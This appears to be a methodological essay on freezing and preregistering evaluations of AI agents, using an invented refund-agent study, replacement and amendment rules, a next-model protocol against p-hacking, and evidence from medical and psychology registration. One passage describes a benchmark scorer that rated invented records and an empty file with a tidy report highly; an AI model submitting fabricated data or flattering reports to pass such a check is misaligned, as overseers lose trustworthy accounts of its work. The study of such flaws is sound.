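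The models were new, but the six decisions and the topic were not. Every document came from one synthetic collection about remote work. The result therefore supports using the short test on another open-weight model facing the same decisions, and the evidence for even that comes from only three families. Usman also tested three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent. The short test again ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.951, but it exaggerated their size. GPT-5.6 Sol's hiring decision moved by 0.45 after five documents but by only 0.05 after 45. None of the 18 long-reading effects was significant after correction for multiple tests.

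### What the refund result supports

Suppose the invented refund team now runs its frozen study. Of the 40 scenarios, the agent decides correctly in 24 under both conditions, in 10 only with the reminder, in 2 only without it, and in 4 under neither. It is therefore correct in 34 scenarios (85%) with the reminder and 26 (65%) without it. The 10-to-2 split among scenarios where only one condition led to a correct decision gives p ≈ 0.039, so the report uses the sentence from the manifest, "The reminder raised correct decisions."

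The measured gain is 20 percentage points, but forty scenarios are too few to estimate it precisely. Its standard error is √(10 + 2 − 8²/40) / 40, or about 8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 36. The true gain may well be in the lower half of that range. A study of this size can't reach p < 0.05 with a gain of less than 15 points (six wins and no losses), so if the reminder's true benefit were 10 points, any significant gain the team found would overstate it.

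This interval treats the forty scenarios as forty separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the team wrote them from eight templates, such as "faulty after 30 days" or "paid partly by voucher", with five scenarios each. If the reminder helps with one voucher case, it probably helps with the next. Let ρ be the correlation between the reminder's effects on two scenarios from the same template, and m the number of scenarios per template. The forty scenarios then carry as much information as

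40 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 18

independent ones, if ρ is 0.3. The interval widens to between −3 and 43 points, which includes no gain at all. Even this is optimistic, because eight templates give only a rough idea of how much templates differ.

If the reminder made no difference in any scenario, each discordant pair would still be equally likely to go either way, because every run samples the model's replies afresh. The p-value of 0.039 is therefore still valid for testing whether the reminder had any effect on these scenarios. But a reminder could help with some templates, hurt with others, and have no average effect across the templates the team might have written. To test for an average benefit, the team should use one outcome per template instead of one per discordant pair.

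Suppose the reminder's net wins in the eight templates were 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and −2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The signs of the six nonzero results can be combined in 2⁶ = 64 ways. In 14 of these, the total is at least as far from zero as the observed 8, so p = 14/64 ≈ 0.22. The manifest specified the test on pairs, so 0.039 remains the confirmatory result, and the team should report 0.22 beside it, labeled as an addition. The team would have done better to include the templates in the manifest.

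Published studies resample such groups whole. Li, Ning and Kong had 96 retail tasks from only 44 customers, so they resampled customers and kept all of a customer's tasks together. Sakib resampled each task along with every set of faults applied to it, and kept the training runs in matched pairs. Neither method helps if there are too few groups. Li, Ning and Kong also used 36 tasks that shared four saved application environments, and they present those results as a description of only those four environments.

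The refund team has to describe its population just as narrowly. Its result extends to the kinds of request that its templates produce, handled by one dated version of the model in one harness, with a simulated customer and a simulated shop. If the team had drawn forty requests at random from the shop's September records, the result would extend to September's customers, except where the simulation is inaccurate. It still might not hold in January, when many customers return presents, or for the next version of the model.

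### Which evidence supports which claim

In the table, a "cut" means episodes set aside from completed data, and a "prospective cohort" means held-out scenarios that the team runs after the freeze.

| Claim about the refund agent | Replay | Retrospective cut | Prospective cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old grader misjudged some episodes | Yes | Yes, for the episodes in the cut | Only for its own episodes |
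| The reminder changes the agent's next action | Yes, in recorded situations | Only if the old runs included the reminder | Yes |
| The reminder leads to more correct decisions | No, because changed episodes leave the record | Only if the old runs included the reminder | Yes |
| The benefit extends beyond the cases that inspired the reminder | No, if those cases are the recordings | Yes, if nobody used the cut earlier | Yes, if nobody used the scenarios earlier |
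| The team couldn't have fitted its plan to the results | No | Only on the team's word that it hadn't looked | Yes, if outsiders can date the freeze and the first run |
| The benefit survives new policies and customers | No | Only for past changes, if the team cut by date | For the period tested |
| The benefit holds for another model or business | No | Only if the data include one and the team withheld it | Only if the cohort includes one |
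| Real customers would see the same benefit | No | Only if the episodes came from real customers | Only if the scenarios are a fair sample of real requests and the simulation is accurate |

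## What happens when the frozen plan turns out to be wrong?

In the invented refund study, the agent did better with the reminder in ten scenarios and worse in two (p ≈ 0.039). Another four scenarios counted as wrong under both conditions. Suppose the logs show that in two of those four the agent never made a decision, because the model provider was down and every request returned an error. The manifest allows one retry after such an error, but the retries failed too, and the manifest doesn't clearly specify what to do next.

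The team could count the four lost episodes as failures, since the manifest treats "no decision" as a failure. Or it could drop both scenarios, as it would if the shop had failed to start. The sign test ignores ties, so p stays at 0.039 either way, and the measured gain barely moves, from 8 in 40 (20 points) to 8 in 38 (21 points). But neither choice recovers what the agent would have done:

| If the two lost scenarios had gone | Split | p |
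|---|---|---|
| Both to the reminder | 12 to 2 | 0.013 |
| One to the reminder, one tied | 11 to 2 | 0.022 |
| Both tied | 10 to 2 | 0.039 |
| One each way | 11 to 3 | 0.057 |
| One to the plain version, one tied | 10 to 3 | 0.092 |
| Both to the plain version | 10 to 4 | 0.18 |

One more win for the plain version would have raised p above 0.05. The plain version won two of the other 38 scenarios, so if the two missing scenarios were like the rest, the chance that it would have won at least one of them is 1 − (36/38)², or about 10%. The team could rerun both scenarios in both conditions once the provider recovers. It has to decide this before anyone knows how the wins split, because it would have a reason to rerun if p were 0.057 and to leave the result alone if p were 0.039.

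### Validity before success

A team has to decide whether an episode was a valid test before checking whether the agent passed, or it will look for faults only in the failures. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 70 of 100 episodes, and a fifth of the successes and a fifth of the failures contain a slow tool call that doesn't affect the result. If the team discards only the failures with a slow call, it removes six episodes and reports 70 out of 94, or 74%. If it applied the same rule to every episode, it would also remove 14 successes, and the rate would stay at 70%.

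Software may not follow the order set in the plan. Kadu and colleagues had registered a rule that put validity first, but in their earlier experiments the program that classified episodes tested for success first, so it never checked whether a success was valid. They later reviewed 53 successes and found nine that a validity-first program would have thrown out under at least one version of its delivery check. Most of the nine passed the corrected check. The researchers don't think this justifies the old procedure, and their later experiments checked validity first.

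### Which runs count?

For those later experiments, Kadu and colleagues specified in advance which runs count. They replace invalid runs from a fixed reserve of two replacements per cell (one scenario under one condition) and six per block (one model on one task). The first five rows below give their rules. Those rules don't cover faulty scenarios, which the checks before the run should catch, so the last row gives the treatment that best fits the other rules.

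| What went wrong | Treatment | How the choice could bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| The provider failed | Replace the run | Longer episodes meet more errors, so the surviving runs are too short and perhaps too easy |
| Promised information never reached the agent | Replace the run | The team may blame delivery when the agent simply didn't look |
| A planned event never fired | Clinic task: replace. Insurance task: count as a failure | Replacing removes agents that skipped the step that triggers the event |
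| The agent used up its budget | Count as a failure | Excluding it removes the agent's slowest failures |
| The grader broke down | Repair and recheck the grader, then replace the run | A new run gives the agent a second chance |
| The scenario was faulty | Exclude it from both conditions, or repair it and run it afresh | The team looks hardest at scenarios that went against it |

The reserve limits how often a team can rerun episodes, but six replacements are a lot in an insurance experiment of 24 episodes. In the Gemini experiment, the provider returned a server error at step 22 of an episode with the policy panel. The researchers replaced the run under their rule, and the second attempt succeeded. It became one of the panel's five wins, against no losses. If they had counted the interrupted run as a failure, the panel would have had four wins and no losses, and p would have been 0.125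 instead of 0.0625. Neither result is significant, but with ten pairs, one replacement can easily decide whether a result is significant.

Outages can also interrupt one condition more often than the other. If each step has a 1% chance of a provider error, errors interrupt about 10% of ten-step episodes and 18% of twenty-step ones. A reminder that makes the refund agent read more pages would therefore lead to more replaced episodes. Running the two conditions back to back doesn't prevent this, because the difference comes from episode length, not the time of day.

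Whether the agent received a piece of information is harder to judge, as an earlier clinic experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 shows. Under the registered rule, the agent counted as having received the session's new location only if it opened the screenshot that showed it. In six of the ten episodes with the location on display, Sonnet opened the screenshot and booked correctly. In three others, it did not open the screenshot and used the old location, although the new one had also reached it as text. Enforcing the rule would have made those three episodes invalid and left six successes out of seven. The researchers never enforced it, rewrote it after seeing the results, and reported six out of ten.

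The new rule is better. Opening a screenshot is part of the agent's behavior, so the original rule, which discarded episodes where the agent didn't look, discarded the failures that the display was supposed to prevent. But the researchers changed the rule after the outcomes were in, and the original rule would also have produced eight invalid attempts against a reserve of six. They publish the results under both rules. The three disputed episodes were ties, so the change affected the size of the benefit but left the p-value at 0.031.

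A planned change that never happens raises the same question. In the clinic task, an agent that books without opening the page with the old location never triggers the session's move. If the team replaces such runs, the result describes only agents that opened the page. If the team counts them as failures, as in the insurance task, the result also covers agents that skipped the page, but an agent that happened to approve the right amount would also fail. Either rule is reasonable, depending on what the team wants to measure, provided the team chooses it beforehand. The choice made no difference in the insurance experiments, because the planned change happened in all 69 counted episodes that called for one.

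Exhausted budgets are simpler to handle. Gemini ran out of actions in all five of its failures with the insurance panel, so a team that dropped those episodes as "incomplete" would report a perfect score. If the budget was too small, the remedy is to run a new experiment with a larger one. The old result still holds for the old budget.

When a grader crashes, the team can often repair it and score the recorded episode instead of running a new one. Disagreeing with a grader that works is a different problem. In Kadu and colleagues' study, Sonnet failed an insurance episode only because it put prose before its final result. Under a looser reading, the episode would have passed, and the split would have been nine to nil (p = 0.004) instead of eight to nil (p = 0.008). Kadu and colleagues kept the registered eight to nil as the result and reported the other figure beside it.

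Frozen rules may also leave a grader unable to decide whether an answer is correct. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model a stored shopping routine that no longer fitted the task. In one pair of tasks, all eight answers picked the cheapest combination, but six didn't state the quantities, and the frozen rules didn't allow the evaluator to fill them in. That left two answers strictly correct and six unknown. Counting the unknowns as failures gives a success rate of 25%, while excluding them gives 100%, based on only two answers. Cao instead reports the six as unknown, and reports separately that all eight picked the cheapest combination.

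### A block that stopped at 21 of 51

Kadu and colleagues also registered the clinic experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, using the same design they had used for Claude Opus 5. The experiment needed 51 counted episodes but had 21 by the cutoff they had set, noon UTC on 25 September 2026.

Somebody edited the program that generates the paper, which changed the hash of a sealed file. The launch check then blocked further runs for nine hours. The researchers restored the file byte for byte and resumed without repeating any counted episode. They list the resumption as a deviation because, under their own rules, a failure of the runner ended the block.

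Sonnet's unfinished results look much like those for Opus. Sonnet failed all seven episodes without extra information and passed at least five of seven when it saw the new location. The researchers report these results for the record but draw no conclusion from them, because the plan required at least 13 complete pairs for a comparison. They had already written the sentence to use for an incomplete block.

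Leaving the seven pairs untested discards some evidence. The experiment stopped because time ran out, not because of its results, so a test on those pairs wouldn't have had the false-positive problem that arises when a team stops once it is ahead. But someone would have had to decide, after seeing the results, whether seven pairs were enough. A team with that freedom will tend to accept a small sample when the results are encouraging and reject it when they are not.

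### A correction that came late

A plan can also leave out a correction for running many tests. Kadu and colleagues corrected the twelve tests in their paper with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on. The multiplier for Sonnet's insurance result was 10, which raised p from 0.008 to 0.08.

They finished the list of tests after the insurance results existed, so they label the correction retrospective for those tests and keep the registered p-value as the insurance result. The Opus clinic experiment had its own correction for two tests, frozen before any outcome existed. The label matters because the length of the list can determine whether a result stays below 0.05, as the Sonnet result would have with a multiplier of six or less.

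The late correction is more believable because it weakens the researchers' own finding and still counts tests that never ran, such as those in a planned GPT-6 experiment, as if they had found nothing. If it had left them out, cancelling an experiment would have made the remaining results look stronger.

### One wrong sentence in the frozen text

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* tests whether agents check the right memory when they can't check them all. An agent inherits six one-line memories, each linked to a source record, and may look up two records before it decides. One memory warns against repeating a discount that had lost customers. In the critical cases, a newer record has withdrawn the warning, but the agent learns this only if it uses a lookup on that memory.

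Six models chose to look up the relevant record in 20% of episodes when their memory contained a warning, compared with 67% when the same memory contained no warning. When the warning was out of date, they still followed it in 116 of 150 episodes. When the experimenter assigned one of the two lookups to the relevant record, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74.0 percentage points. A second run with new wording produced a gain of 72.7 points. The experimenter knew which record mattered, so these gains show how much better checking could achieve, but the method couldn't be used in deployment.

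The third run used a held-out scenario about choosing a supplier, and the gain was only 61.3 percentage points, from 38 to 130 out of 150. After committing that analysis, the author found a mistake in the frozen text. According to one sentence, the current supply contract "now expires in 3 days", but an earlier passage implied a later date. According to the source record, a new supplier would need six weeks to start, so the agent was arguably right to hesitate. In 20 episodes it received the current record and still didn't switch suppliers, and in 17 of those it mentioned the deadline in its stated reasons.

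The easiest fix would have been to drop those 17 episodes, which leaves 130 successes in 133, or 98%. But this removes only failures, even though the agents that succeeded had read the same faulty sentence. Some agents might also have refused to switch for another reason without the deadline.

The author instead changed the one sentence, deposited the new version publicly, and ran all 900 episodes of the scenario again. The new counts were 36 and 146 out of 150, a gain of 73.3 points (95% interval 68.7 to 77.3). Since 146 out of 150 is 97%, the shortcut would have been nearly right, but the author could only learn that by running the scenario again.

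The paper reports 61.3 and 73.3 side by side and never averages them. An average of 67.3 would describe neither text. Keeping the old figure also protects readers against a bias that the new run can't remove. The held-out result was the lowest of the three, and perhaps nobody would have reread the scenario so closely if it had come out at 74 points. One of the other texts might still contain a mistake that raised its result. The corrected run was also worse in one respect, since the gain was positive in five of the six models, compared with all six in the original.

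### A frozen outcome that measured the wrong thing

The correction strengthened the stale-memory result, but a correction in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) weakened that paper's result. In its benchmark, agents must download trade-style records from an unreliable data service, remove the duplicates and submit a clean set. The original scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report about it, but never compared the records with the true ones. An invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

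Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a stress test with this scorer as the measure, and the test confirmed their prediction. When they scored the same episodes against the true records, the effect disappeared. They report both results.

The evaluation followed its plan, but the plan couldn't show whether agents do the job. The prediction held for the registered score, which doesn't measure correct work because it can't distinguish invented records from real ones. Scoring against the true records came later and so isn't the confirmatory analysis, but a reader who wants to know whether agents do the job should rely on it.

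Some flaws in a frozen plan can't be fixed by rescoring. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' harness, the model's only decision was whether to retry or skip after a fault. It never skipped in 120 episodes, and more episodes of the same kind wouldn't have shown what skipping does. The researchers recommend first running scripts that always retry or always skip, to see whether the choice affects the score.

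Running the wrong agent is another fault of this kind. Suppose the refund team finds that a configuration error sent all 80 episodes to an older version of the model than the one in the manifest. The results are valid for the older model, but they don't test the registered hypothesis. The team has to run the frozen study again with the right model and publish both sets of results. The second run is still a fair test as long as the team hasn't changed the reminder, the scenarios or the grader since seeing the first results.

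### When may a team amend the plan?

A natural objection to freezing a plan is that it preserves mistakes. A team that spots a bad rule must either follow it or report a deviation, and may follow it for fear of looking careless. The stale-memory study had to report a figure its author knew was distorted, and it took 900 more episodes to produce a better one to put beside it.

The usual reply is that a freeze doesn't forbid amendments. It requires the team to date them, give reasons and report the amended result beside the original. What the team may do then depends on when it finds the fault:

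| When the fault comes to light | What the team may do | What readers should see |
|---|---|---|
| Before any outcome exists | Change the plan and freeze it again | The new plan, with the old one kept |
| During the run, with outcomes hidden | Amend the rule for both conditions, or start again | Which episodes ran under which version |
| After the outcomes, if the recordings are enough | Recompute every episode in both conditions | Both results, with the original marked as such |
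| After the outcomes, if the agent might have acted differently | Freeze a corrected version and run it afresh | Both results, never pooled |

Cao's study needed a small technical repair just before its last tasks ran, because the manifests lacked a field for the random seed, which the runner required. The seed, 0, was already frozen in another file. The runner checked the hashes, then copied the manifest into memory and added the seed there, leaving the file unchanged. Every request log shows a seed of 0, and a check of 3,405 files found none changed. Cao disclosed the repair in a paragraph. If the seed hadn't been frozen anywhere, the same repair would have been a new choice.

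Kadu and colleagues follow nearly the same rules as the table. They record a design change in a dated addendum before the runs it governs. If they find a defect after the outcomes are in, they recompute the archived values in an addendum and keep each old value beside the new one. In one case, the plan named one method for confidence intervals, but the program used another under the same name, giving an interval of 39 to 91 points for Sonnet's insurance result instead of 37 to 92. They published the interval from the registered method and an erratum.

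Their records also show where the reply to the objection is weak. One family of experiments collected 19 addenda, each with a stated reason, but few readers will work through them all to find out how much freedom the researchers had in total. In one case, four attempts, one of which counted, ran under a manifest that an amendment replaced midway, and only the old manifest's hash survives. Readers can tell that the manifest changed but not what it used to contain, so a team should archive every superseded file along with its hash.

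Even so, the reply is stronger than the objection. Without a freeze, the stale-memory study could have corrected its sentence, rerun the scenario and published only 73.3, and nobody would have known about the 61.3. The serious problem arises when the original and amended results support different conclusions. If the refund team's amended rule moved p from 0.057 to 0.039, publishing both figures would be honest but leave the question open, and the team would need fresh scenarios to answer it.

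## Does committing in advance make results more reliable?

A freeze takes time for the invented refund team and may force it to report a figure it knows to be distorted, but it should make the results more reliable. The most direct test of this with language models is in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah. They ran two analyses in eleven ways, noted which versions gave a false result, and checked whether the same versions gave it again on the next model released.

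### Preregistering for the next model

Their protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the whole procedure on current models, with as many trials as needed.
2. Preregister it, together with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a provider releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and treat the result as the confirmatory one.

Researchers can't try out an evaluation on a model that doesn't exist yet. But they could still skip an inconvenient model unless the eligibility rule is precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting thresholds, such as a maximum price per token or a minimum benchmark score.

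They tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model labels 100 peer reviews as human-written or AI-generated. The reviews date from 2020, before the public had chatbots, so the true share of AI-generated reviews is presumably zero. In the other, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries, each covering two consecutive days, and picks the day with fewer calories. A dishonest researcher would want the model to pick the second day more often, to make it look as if a diet programme begun between the two days had worked. There was no programme, and the second day had fewer calories in 49% of the pairs.

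The eleven configurations varied the prompt, the number of items per request and the sampling settings. One asked the model to consider evidence for the answer the researcher wanted, and another included labelled examples. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The researchers ran all this on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Fourteen of the models came out before the preregistration of 25 March 2026 and six came out after it. The main measure was

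mitigation rate = hacks that failed on the next model / all hacks that had a next model,

where the next model is the next release that gave valid answers under the same configuration. The rate was 17/23, or 73.9%, for the reviews (95% interval 53.5 to 87.5) and 32/44, or 72.7%, for the diaries (58.2 to 83.7).

Most of these comparisons used models that already existed. In the preregistered test, the first eligible release was xAI's Grok 4.20, six days after the registration. Seven configurations had given a false result on the model just before it, GPT 5.4, and six of the seven failed on Grok. GPT 5.4 wasn't on the registered list of pilot models, but using it didn't inflate the result, since the count would have been five out of five with GPT 5.3 Chat as the earlier model. Either way, the numbers are tiny and come from one pair of models.

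### How much of this is chance?

A result that barely meets a low threshold will often miss it on a second try, whether or not anyone preregistered it. The mitigation rate therefore needs to be compared with how often the next model gave the false result when the previous one had not. Thomas and colleagues don't report this rate, but readers can calculate it from their published figures for each model and configuration.

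| Task | Next model gave the false result after a successful hack | Next model gave it after no hack |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 6 of 23 (26%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |
| Food diaries | 12 of 44 (27%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |

For the diaries, choosing a configuration because it had worked before gave the researcher almost no advantage, which is what the protocol is supposed to achieve. But the false result still appeared about a quarter of the time, because 53% is a low threshold for 100 items. A model that picked days at random would reach it in 31% of runs. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs 59%, and only two of the 184 valid results reached that. Both fell below 59% on the next model. The researchers deliberately set the lower threshold so that small shifts would be visible with so few items.

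For the reviews, a tuned configuration did keep some of its advantage, at 26% against 10%.

Ten of the twelve diary hacks that carried over came from two configurations. One used the prompt with labelled examples. The other used the plainest prompt with a sampling setting that should have no effect at temperature zero, where the model already picks its most likely word. Without that setting, the same prompt passed the threshold on five models but never on two in a row. Some apparently persistent hacks are probably run-to-run variation near 53%.

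The protocol also worked against a hypothetical, more strategic opponent. At least 60% of hacks still failed when the opponent registered either the configuration with the highest false rate on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. Within a single provider's models, at least 50% failed, though the samples were small. Waiting for a new model without registering anything would not have given the same protection. Four of the six later models had at least one configuration that produced a false result, and a researcher who had not committed to a configuration could have searched for it.

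A safeguard against false results would be useless if it also suppressed true ones. To check, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. Testing with the next model detected the effect about as often as measuring again with the same model. However, those effects were in the diaries, where any competent model could find them. The refund reminder, if it works, changes what a particular model does. In Kadu and colleagues' insurance task, displaying the new limit helped Claude Sonnet 5, while Claude Opus 5 did well without it. A team that found the benefit on Sonnet and registered a test on Opus would have found nothing, and readers might have taken a real effect for a fluke. Running fresh scenarios on the old model as well would help to distinguish a model-specific effect from a fluke.

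Both tasks also involve assigning a single label to each item. An agent takes many steps through a harness, and a team can tune the harness, the tools and the grader as well as the prompt. The experiment did not test whether results from tuning these other parts carry over more or less often.

### Medical trials before and after registration

Medicine has much more experience with committing in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit (57%), compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). All the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

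Some other explanations for the drop in positive results don't fit. About the same share of trials used a placebo comparison in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later drugs weren't tested against noticeably stronger alternatives. Nearly all the later trials had industry support, which ought to favour positive results. Most tellingly, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, about half of them could have reported a success, much as before 2000.

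However, the later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. For example, approvals of new heart drugs began to fall in about 1998, perhaps because there were fewer good drugs left to find. Most of the later trials were also registered after they began, though before they were published. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded in the 1990s.

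Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, avoided much of this problem by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, since these trials had tested similar treatments for the same outcome. Trials without prospective registration tended to show larger effects. The ratio of their odds ratios to those of prospectively registered trials was 0.81. So if a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20% in the prospectively registered trials, the others would typically show a cut of 35% (0.80 × 0.81 ≈ 0.65).

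The 95% interval for that ratio is 0.65 to 1.02, which just includes no difference. The prospectively registered trials were also larger, with a median of 242 patients compared with 87 in the unregistered ones, and small trials often show larger effects for reasons unrelated to registration. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* describes the same pattern in trials of exercise after knee replacement, where the prospectively registered trials were also better in other respects, with lower ratings for risk of bias.

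### Psychology papers with and without a plan

The largest contrast in psychology involves registered reports, which a journal reviews and accepts in principle before anyone collects the data. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. In the registered reports, 56% of the primary results were negative, compared with 4% in the ordinary papers.

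Besides dating the plan, a registered report lets reviewers correct the design before the study is run and commits the journal to publishing the result, even if it is negative. To isolate the effect of the plan, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, excluded registered reports and paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 non-preregistered ones from the same year that cited similar literature. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. The preregistered studies did use power calculations more often to justify their sample sizes, and typically had larger samples.

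Van den Akker and colleagues summarise two earlier comparisons that mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistrations and found moderate differences. Toth and colleagues counted 48% positive results with registration and 66% without, while Schäfer and Schwarz counted 64% and 79%. Vaccaro takes the smaller effects and more frequent null results in preregistered work as early evidence that the reforms are succeeding. The matched comparison suggests that the promise to publish accounts for much of this pattern.

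A dated plan may still have an effect despite this result. Larger samples detect more real effects, which raises the share of positive results and could hide a fall in the number of false ones. But the result should worry anyone who relies on a manifest alone. The refund team's manifest fixes how the team will analyse the 80 episodes, but it doesn't oblige them to publish if the reminder fails.

Nearly all of this evidence is observational, because nobody randomly assigned researchers to register or not. People who volunteer a plan may already be more careful, which would make registration look better than it is. They may also register the hypotheses they trust most, which would produce more positive results and make registration look worse. Wiseman and colleagues, who compared registered and unregistered papers from seventeen years of a parapsychology journal, call their favourable result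 circumstantial.

None of these studies compares frozen with unfrozen evaluations of agents. The case for freezing agent evaluations therefore rests on calculations of how selective choices can skew results, the experiment with the next model, and analogy with fields where the effect of registration is uncertain.

### Plans that nobody checks

Weak enforcement may be one reason the effects of registration are hard to see. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles, nearly all about medicine, that had compared publications with their registered plans. An estimated 29% to 37% of studies departed from the plan on a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% on a secondary one. These figures include departures that the investigators disclosed, because most of the 89 articles didn't record whether departures were disclosed.

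*Comparing dream to reality* compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. Two followed their plans completely, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that their papers didn't fully disclose. These departures concerned the statistical analysis in 13 studies and the exclusion criteria in 12. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers (28%) in its sample followed their plans or disclosed every departure.

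Telling reviewers about the plan may not be enough. In one trial, which the 2023 review mentions, medical journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, and the number of discrepancies did not fall detectably. Agent evaluations can automate part of this check, because a program can compare every file, including the grader and the prompts, with its hash in seconds. But if the exclusion rule is written in English, someone still has to check the excluded episodes against it.

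### Does it slow down exploration?

Søgaard and colleagues write their discussion as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who is for preregistration, and Socart, who is against it. Zeny points out that exploratory work wouldn't need a registration. Socart worries that if a registration makes a paper look more trustworthy, supervisors will steer their students towards questions with predictable answers.

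He also describes two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect the same method to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a different method wins and publishes that result, vaguely implying that she had expected it. Bob looks for more datasets until the method he favours wins. Ann has misdescribed her work, but her finding is useful and Bob's is not, and a researcher who has publicly committed to a prediction may be tempted to act like Bob. Zeny answers that Ann should be able to reclassify her study as exploratory. She would lose only the claim to have predicted the result, and a later preregistered study could confirm what she found.

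Committing in advance can lead researchers to keep a method they no longer think is best, as happened to one student in Hofman and colleagues' trial of their two-stage protocol. Six doctoral students had 90 minutes each to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One had registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the average answer, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept the average because of the plan. The student could have switched, since the protocol had a field for reporting such changes. The sessions also showed why the researchers wanted a protocol, because three of the six students, when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, described going back to the test data to try again. The trial was too small to show how common either reaction is.

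Some evidence suggests that committing to a plan in advance doesn't make papers dull. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity. Those ratings can't cover studies that nobody attempted, which Socart has in mind.

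Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory work where a false positive could do serious harm, as with medical or legal systems. Elsewhere, they argue, other researchers correct mistakes quickly and easily. This rule is sensible for agents too. A shop comparing ten wordings of a reminder can explore freely, but a company that wants to let an agent pay out refunds without supervision should freeze the test it uses to justify that decision.

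### Models that don't last

Registration may delay a study until the model it tests is out of date, but this risk depends on the kind of registration. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers must approve the plan first, which could take months. An ordinary preregistration adds almost no delay because, as Hofman and colleagues note, it only needs a third party to date the plan.

The next-model protocol even makes use of frequent model releases. For a researcher willing to accept a model from any of four providers, the average wait for the next release from a random day in the period that Thomas and colleagues studied was 14.5 days, and the median was 10.3. With only OpenAI's six models from the same list, the average wait would have been about 38 days. A shop that runs its refund agent on one particular model wants to know about that model, so a result on the next release may not answer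 its question.

### Cheap runs and spare registrations

When a run costs a dollar, a team can do trial runs in secret and register only what worked. Vaccaro compares this with meta-analysis, where anyone can re-analyse the published literature at almost no cost. Researchers in that field still came to endorse PROSPERO, a registry for planned reviews, because reviewers had so much room to choose studies and outcomes selectively. The comparison shows that registration can be worthwhile even when repetition is cheap, though registration doesn't prevent secret trial runs.

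Registering a plan before a model is released prevents researchers from testing the model first, but they could still register many plans and show only one. If someone had secretly registered all eleven diary configurations, three would have given the false result on Grok 4.20. AsPredicted makes it harder to register many similar plans by blocking near-duplicate submissions.

### Borrowed credit

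A registration can also make a weak study look strong. Hofman and colleagues warn that a team can preregister a measure that has little to do with success in practice, or a test on unrepresentative data. Zhang and colleagues' first scorer, which gave invented records nearly perfect scores, was part of a preregistered test. Readers have a better chance of finding such faults if they read the plan, which states what the team meant to measure, instead of treating the word "preregistered" as a seal of quality.

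Vaccaro also addresses the objection that any single registered design is arbitrary. The refund team tests one reminder on one model, and another wording might have failed. She proposes registering a set of models and prompts, with a rule for combining the results. For the refund study, testing three reminders on three models would take 480 episodes instead of 80, if each model's episodes without a reminder served as the comparison for all three reminders. A team that can't run that many episodes can still publish a sound result about one reminder, as long as it doesn't claim to have shown that reminders work in general.
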